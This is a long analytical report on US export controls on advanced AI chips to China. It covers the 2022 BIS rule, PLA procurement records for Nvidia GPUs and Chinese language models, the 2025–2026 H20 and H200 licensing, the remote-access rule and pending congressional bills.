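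BIS also restricted certain goods for use in Chinese supercomputers, whoever owned them. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second, within 41,600 cubic feet. At the highest 64-bit speed on Nvidia's data sheet, about 5,100 A100s would reach the 64-bit threshold. This part of the rule still depended on what the exporter knew about the buyer's plans.

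BIS extended its controls on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List to cover more foreign-made goods. The 28 organisations included the National University of Defense Technology, seven national supercomputing centres, the supercomputer maker Sugon and several AI companies. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts based on American technology were made abroad, so its ordinary controls could not keep them from these buyers. Neither Sitonholy nor Beijing Hengsheng was among the 28.

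### Did CSET influence the rule?

*Silicon Twist* could have influenced the controls, since it appeared about two months before the letter to Nvidia and four months before the rule. But BIS described its restrictions as the result of "extensive" government consideration, and two months is a short time to develop a new kind of control, agree on thresholds and notify companies. The study is more likely to have reached officials who were already working on the problem than to have prompted them to start.

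The strongest resemblance is the move from controlling buyers to controlling chips with particular features. The reasoning also overlaps. BIS wrote, in explaining its restrictions on American support for Chinese chipmaking, that military-civil fusion weakened the existing controls by making it harder to tell which items were for prohibited uses.

The rule also departed from CSET's advice. *Silicon Twist* had argued that controls based on chip features would need allies' support to be effective, but BIS called its new chip control "unilateral" and promised to replace it if an international export control group adopted one. The study had also warned against an embargo. The new control did not cover most chips, but its presumption of denial for all of China came close to an embargo on those above the thresholds. That part of the rule made little use of CSET's idea of screening individual customers.

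The text of the rule provides no evidence of a direct link to CSET's research. It cites earlier Entity List decisions and the US intelligence community's 2021 threat assessment, but no think tank. CSET could still have influenced the rule through briefings or conversations, since an agency need not credit everything its officials have read. Nikkei Asia mentioned CSET's findings in an article on the Nvidia and AMD restrictions, according to CSET's *U.S. tightens chip export rules to China, hitting Nvidia and AMD*, but this shows only that journalists found the research relevant.

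Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, and Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow, may have carried its ideas into government when they took White House technology posts in early 2021. Both left CSET before it published either report on the PLA's purchases, so their appointments are better evidence of the standing of its earlier work than of the effect of *Silicon Twist*.

Officials also had their own reasons to change course. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) connects the rule to a new approach that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had previewed in a speech on 16 September. The rule describes at length how BIS had listed Chinese supercomputing organisations in 2015, 2019 and 2021. BIS did not need procurement research to learn that a listed buyer could keep buying, because it already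 knew that the National University of Defense Technology had used an alias.

Khan's 2021 policy brief for CSET is another possible source for the October rule, although the rule went against his advice to keep permitting commercial chip sales. He favoured much tougher controls on chipmaking equipment, advising the United States and its allies to restrict the most advanced machines and presume denial of licences. The October rule also restricted advanced chipmaking equipment, with a presumption of denial for most Chinese-owned factories producing advanced chips. Its equipment controls were closer to Khan's advice, published 21 months earlier, than its chip thresholds were to the proposals in *Silicon Twist*.

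## 2023 to 2026: newer purchase records and changing rules on chip sales

PLA units continued to request Nvidia's chips after the October 2022 thresholds took effect. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick examined thousands of AI-related documents that the PLA had published over three years. They found hundreds of notices from 2023 to 2026 asking for advanced American-designed AI hardware. The 2020 records had yielded only 97 identifiable chips.

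These notices are requests for proposals, not contract awards. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which needed a US licence for export to China. It planned to use them with two Chinese language models for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, which probably concerns how objects look to radar and heat sensors. A July 2025 notice was for a server with H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". In July 2024 a PLA unit had tried to rent ten million core hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide V100 or A100 GPUs.

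None of these orders is large. Sixteen H100s fill two eight-GPU servers, and about 1,140 processor cores running non-stop would provide ten million core hours in a year. A supplier could also have met the 2024 request without a restricted chip, since the V100 fell below the 2022 limits. More importantly, a request doesn't prove that the unit received what it asked for. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot tell from their documents how widely the PLA uses American chips.

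### Requests, awards and one large contract

A second set of records covers more years. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) announced a study of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a chip model. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 and its H100 in 58. The A800 and H800, versions of those chips that Nvidia altered to stay within the 2022 limits, appear in 70 and 17 respectively.

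Some of the A100 records may predate the ban on that chip. But nearly all of the 58 H100 records must date from after the H100 was restricted, because officials did so in August 2022, before Nvidia had begun selling the chip widely.

"Acquiring" is too strong a word for most of the 540 records, which The Wire China describes as cases in which PLA units and academies "sought out" particular models. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, also has a commercial interest in making exporters worry about their customers. But its records do include awards. The National University of Defense Technology, on the Entity List since 2015, awarded a contract worth about $55 million for a 474-node computing cluster to Digital China, a distributor listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange. That is more than the combined value of all the priced AI contracts in CSET's 2020 records, but the announcement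 does not name the cluster's processors.

WireScreen also found failed tenders and supplier shortages, which suggests that the controls were delaying the PLA and raising its costs, though they did not cut off its chip supply. WireScreen does not estimate the size of either effect.

CSET's 2025 study of military suppliers avoided the problem with requests by counting only contract awards. It counted 2,857 awards over two years, or about 119 a month, compared with 43 a month in the 2020 records, although a different search could account for much of the increase. Cole McFaul, a co-author of the study, said the range of technologies "speaks to our limited ability to really hammer or constrain China's military modernization". McFaul later argued for restricting chips, but his remark suggests he sees limits to what restrictions can achieve.

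CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (February 2026) examines thousands of PLA purchase requests from 2023 and 2024. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) reports that many of them were for small sums and had short deadlines. He thinks the PLA was trying out many applications cheaply to see which worked. This is consistent with the 2020 records, in which most suppliers won a single contract.

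### Can the PLA rely on American chips?

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, said the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that China did not need them to build its military. The argument is serious, although he had an obvious commercial reason to make it. A general planning for war with the United States would be unwise to equip a missile system with processors that Washington might have tampered with or could stop replacing.

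The purchase records partly support him. Many of the documents that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require domestic technology, but the same collection includes the requests for H100s and H20s. The requirements and the requests are compatible if the PLA prefers Chinese chips for equipment it will take to war and is less strict about the chips its laboratories use. A laboratory that loses its supply of GPUs can keep using the ones it has.

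A request for domestic chips may also be weak evidence that the buyer intends to use them. Live in the Future summarises an April 2026 investigation by Sunny Cheung and Kai-shing Lau for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation. They reviewed tender documents from at least seven Chinese institutions and found requests for "domestic chips" with memory specifications that Nvidia's H200, with 141 gigabytes, could meet but no Chinese chip in production could. Counting how often PLA notices ask for Chinese hardware is therefore a weaker measure of the PLA's independence from foreign chips.

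### Buying the model instead of the chip

The PLA can also benefit from American chips without obtaining any. McFaul and Bresnick found requests for systems built on large language models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other Chinese companies. Many of these models, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed chips.

In an August 2025 notice, a PLA unit requested a DeepSeek model for translation, flight path analysis and image comparison, among other jobs. Another notice was for a DeepSeek-based system to control a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber operations training ground that could work with DeepSeek and similar models, with functions including "intelligent attack".

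Checking the chip buyer would not catch this because the buyer is a civilian developer, a problem *Silicon Twist* had pointed out in 2022. Models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's, widen this gap in the controls because a military contractor can install one on whatever hardware it has. The PLA then benefits from the AI company's chips even if the company never sells it anything.

Restricting chips for a whole country does affect this route, because it limits what the AI company can train. This is the main reason McFaul and Bresnick expect controls on civilian companies to slow the military too. They infer this from the PLA's use of commercial models. They did not measure how much worse a PLA system becomes when its underlying model was trained on fewer chips, and for translating documents the difference might be small. They also mention reports that Chinese laboratories trained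 models on the outputs of American ones, a practice that chip controls do not prevent.

### Thresholds tighten, then loosen

The A800, an A100 with a slower chip-to-chip link, showed how easily a chipmaker could design around the 2022 rule. It had been lawful to sell to ordinary Chinese customers for roughly a year when BIS dropped the link-speed condition in October 2023. The A800 and H800 then needed licences too.

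Nvidia then offered the H20, which has much less computing power but 96 gigabytes of fast memory. A chip running a trained model spends much of its time reading the model from memory, so the H20 was better at running AI models than its computing power suggested. The administration of President Donald Trump halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The PLA's request for an H20 server also dates from July 2025.

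### The H200 and its ten approved buyers

The larger change came in December 2025, when Trump opened the way for sales of the H200, a more powerful chip that Chinese companies could use to train models as well as run them. In January 2026, BIS replaced its near-automatic refusals with individual reviews. The US government eventually approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

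The H200 rule returned to controlling the buyer, but more strictly than the Entity List had. A company needed approval before it could buy any H200s, so without approval the hypothetical distributor in Shenzhen would get none, even if its order form raised no suspicion. The rule also restricted end use by requiring certification that the chips would not serve military purposes.

The condition does little to stop the military from using models that approved buyers train on the chips. Alibaba was one of those buyers, and the PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s planned to run Alibaba's Qwen-32B on them. Alibaba could keep every H200 in its own data centre, comply fully with the certification, and still train the model the laboratory wants next. In a letter that the House Select Committee on China published, John Moolenaar called for rigorous enforcement of the certification even if that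 stopped H200 exports altogether. If "military purposes" includes the later use of a model, it is hard to see how any leading Chinese AI company could sign the certification.

Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, testified in April 2026 that no H200 chips had been sent to China. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By late August China had approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company had an American licence, which James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

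Sales then rose quickly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped the shipments, but not why or whether the halt was permanent.

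The military requests are tiny compared with these quantities. Sixteen chips are 0.16 percent of a 10,000-chip delivery. An inspector would need a very precise count to notice that sixteen were missing, and could not tell from a count whether someone at a data centre was running a military job. Officials may also have had little time for such questions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

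### A rule for affiliates, on hold

BIS also tried to fix the older system of lists. On 30 September 2025 it published a rule that extended restrictions on certain listed organisations to companies in which they owned at least 50 percent.

The rule was in effect for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason.

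The affiliates rule restricts sales based solely on who the end user is. Judging by the 2020 purchase records, it might have roughly doubled the number of PLA suppliers under restriction, but it would still have missed most PLA suppliers.

### Chips that stay abroad

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without importing them by renting time in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. Bresnick reports that ByteDance and Alibaba train models this way. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against this, effective 19 November. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

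Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to certain foreign companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

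"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, in one data centre or several linked ones. The unit is the product of speed and number length that BIS used in 2022, on which an A100 scores 4,992:

12,000,000 ÷ 4,992 ≈ 2,404

A data centre can therefore offer Chinese companies the equivalent of about 2,400 A100s before the rule applies. That limit would constrain a laboratory training a leading model, but a PLA unit with needs as modest as those in the July 2024 request would stay well below it.

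This is legally an end-use control because it depends on what the data centre does with the chips, but in practice it restricts customers by nationality and does not distinguish military customers from civilian ones. It is better suited to slowing the companies whose models the PLA adopts than to identifying the PLA itself.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts companies based in the United States. BIS cited the risk that buyers in those five countries would pass the chips on. Lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

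### The bills before Congress

Congress has been moving to take some of these decisions away from the administration. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded lawmakers to remove the GAIN AI Act, a chip-export measure, from the annual defence bill. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three new measures into the next bill, over Beijing's objections (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed them, according to a Politico report of 3 December quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to add them to the bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

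- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also address remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines, and give allies 150 days to align their own rules.

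The Blackwell ban is based on a performance threshold. Location tracking would help enforce any of the controls, since it could show that a chip sold to a customer in Singapore was now in Shenzhen. Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. But if an approved Chinese company kept a chip in its own building, tracking would confirm the chip's location without showing who was using it.

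### Would China build its own chips anyway?

The best argument against chip controls is that they give Chinese chipmakers customers they could not otherwise win. Without competition from Nvidia, Huawei can sell weaker processors at home and spend the revenue on developing better ones. If it catches up, the United States loses both the sales and the ability to cut off supply. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

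The H200 episode counts against this argument. Washington offered the chips, and Beijing turned most of them away. Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks it did so because it would rather build demand for its own industry. Bresnick argues that China has pursued self-sufficiency for more than a decade and will continue whatever Washington sells it, since Washington could always change its mind. Critics could answer that Beijing came to think this way because of four years of American restrictions, but its thinking did not change when the restrictions were lifted in 2026.

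China is also far behind in making AI chips. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. These figures come from a supporter of controls. Total output may also understate what the PLA could get if it had priority access to Chinese chips, because it asks for sixteen GPUs at a time and does not need a large share of national production.

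Bresnick calls export controls "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time". He does not expect them to hold back Chinese military AI in every area, and notes that several applications, particularly in computer vision, can run without advanced chips. Drones, other autonomous vehicles and surveillance made up more than half of the AI contracts in the 2020 records, so much of what the PLA was already buying may not have needed such chips.
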